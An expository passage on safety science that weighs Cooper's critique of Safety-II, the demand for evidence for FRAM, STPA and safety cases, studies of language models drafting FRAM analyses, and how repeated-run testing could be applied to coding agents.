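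M. D. Cooper argues in *The Emperor has no clothes* that organisations and regulators adopted Safety-II and related ideas on faith. He found no peer-reviewed empirical evidence that any of their main propositions is valid or that adopting these ideas reduces injuries. Apart from FRAM, he writes, their advocates offer no new practical tools and rely on existing Safety-I methods. If injuries fall at a company that adopts Safety-II, nobody can therefore tell whether the new ideas or the old methods caused the drop.

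Cooper also objects that the advocates have not said what should replace injuries as a measure. Hollnagel has called safety an "epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product of how people work that does not influence the work. An organisation that accepts this still has to check whether changing how people work changes safety. Cooper's best evidence that it may not comes from the Australian construction industry, which has tracked positive indicators, such as actions taken to improve safety, since 1994. Researchers have seldom found a reliable link between these indicators and safety outcomes.

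Some of his other arguments are poor. For example, he notes that 5,333 of about 125 million American workers suffered a fatal injury in 2019, whereas 125,000 could have died if only 99.9 per cent had remained unharmed, and he presents the difference as a possible benefit of focusing on the negative. But the 99.9 per cent is arbitrary, and nobody has shown that deaths would rise to that level if safety staff also studied successful work.

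Cooper calls deep-sea fishing, where captains keep fishing in ever more dangerous conditions, "pure RE [resilience engineering] philosophy in action". Formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal accidents there, which is good evidence for those structures but not against resilience engineering. Provan and colleagues recommend monitoring safety margins and giving up production to protect them, and the captains did neither. Cooper also groups Safety-II with Dekker's call for "safety anarchists", although Hollnagel presents Safety-II as an addition to existing safety work.

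FRAM is a way of analysing work and cannot prevent an injury by itself, but researchers can still test the combined effect of the analysis, discussion and changes, as the Dutch team intended to.

Two studies now partly qualify Cooper's broadest claim, that no peer-reviewed evidence tests any of the propositions. The study of Dutch wards provides peer-reviewed evidence that actual work differs from protocols in ways staff find useful to discuss, and the simulator study tested the couplings of a FRAM model, with discouraging results. Cooper's narrower claim, that nobody has shown a reduction in injuries, still holds because neither study measured injuries or concerned workplace safety, which is his subject.

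### Theories that never compete

Like Safety-II, other approaches to safety lack such evidence. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) write that systematic reviews keep finding many publications about each safety theory but very few evaluations of interventions, most of them poor. They make the same criticism of risk assessment, behavioural safety and resilience engineering. Provan also co-wrote the proposal for guided adaptability, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

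Rae and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a line of research makes progress if each new theory predicts something its rivals do not, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. Newton's physics passed this test when astronomers found the planets it had predicted. Rae and colleagues argue that FRAM and Leveson's model STAMP have both produced many case studies, but none in which the two make different, testable predictions. They add that STAMP has hardly changed since 2004. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, are standard in nuclear power, aviation and rail, yet researchers have hardly studied whether they make systems safer.

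Cooper's demand for evidence therefore applies to the established methods too. Safety-II still has to meet it, but a hospital that chose STPA or a risk matrix instead would face the same lack of evidence.

The comparisons of STPA and FRAM described earlier suggest a way to test the two methods against each other. Before the X-ray department installs its software, three teams could each list the ten most likely ways for an urgent scan to wait too long. One team would use FRAM, another would use STPA, and the third would be experienced staff using no special method. The hospital would seal the lists for a year and then count how many late scans happened in a way that was on each list. If the experienced staff's list matched as many late scans as the other two, the methods would have added little.

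Rae and colleagues also want researchers to prefer real cases to worked examples. An invented case like the X-ray department can explain a method, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

### Language models as FRAM analysts

Building a FRAM model takes a lot of effort, which is one reason few teams repeat an analysis. Language models may reduce this effort. *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models* (Slater, 2025) describes how an analyst can give a language model a written account of a process and get back a file that opens in the FRAM Model Visualiser. Slater has helped develop methods for this software, so his account is not an independent evaluation.

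In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton asked Google Bard to analyse how an English hospital arranges an emergency CT scan. Its first answer had eight functions and left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When the researchers pointed this out, it added three functions for the transfer. It also left many aspects unconnected to any other function, and a considerable number remained unconnected after the researchers told it to leave none.

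The researchers found Bard's description of variability plausible but too focused on errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow guidelines. It contained little about trade-offs. For example, a radiologist has to divide her time between assessing new requests and reporting on finished scans, and may not want to interrupt a difficult case to look at a request. Bard's answer thus resembled the Safety-I view that Hollnagel designed FRAM to avoid. The researchers also asked Bard to criticise its own work in the role of a radiographer or a safety specialist, and found this useful for getting other perspectives.

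The study was exploratory, and one of the researchers already knew the CT process, which made the omissions easier to spot. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini when each carried out STPA and FRAM on its own. Both models had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions better.

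The two models in the exploratory study, Bard and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. A current model may well include the patient transfer and connect all the aspects, but its output will still miss a habit like the radiologist's skim unless somebody asks her about it and puts the answer in the prompt.

Language models could also make FRAM look more reliable than it is. If ten analysts give the same description to the same language model, their FRAM models will probably be much alike and their kappa will be high, even if all ten FRAM models omit the same function. Researchers who measure agreement should therefore also check the FRAM models against observations of the work.

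### Which findings apply to AI systems

Analysts who use FRAM will disagree about AI systems too, because their disagreement comes from the freedom the method gives them, which is the same whether a nurse or a coding agent performs the function.

The testing method from the driving simulator can be applied to AI systems, but the percentages cannot, since they describe how people reacted to other cars. The method suits software better than people, because a human reviewer who is given the same code twice will remember it the second time. An engineer can give a coding agent the same task 100 times with a precise prompt and 100 times with a vague one, keeping everything else the same. If the agent leaves out a permission check in 10 runs with the precise prompt and 25 with the vague one, the difference is unlikely to be chance, which is evidence of a coupling between the prompt and the quality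 of the code. Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt also show how much the agent varies when the prompt stays the same.

Such results can depend heavily on the conditions. When a truck replaced the slower car in the simulation, the outcome for the faster oncoming traffic changed for 8 of the 15 functions. A company should therefore repeat the tests whenever it upgrades the model.

The Dutch trial provides little evidence about AI, because it examined how people on hospital wards reconcile lists of drugs, but its original design would work well for AI. A hospital that plans to introduce new software ward by ward can randomise the order at little extra cost and give half the wards a FRAM analysis beforehand. It should keep the same version of the software throughout, or at least record every update. Otherwise, the wards that start last may do better only because they received a better model.
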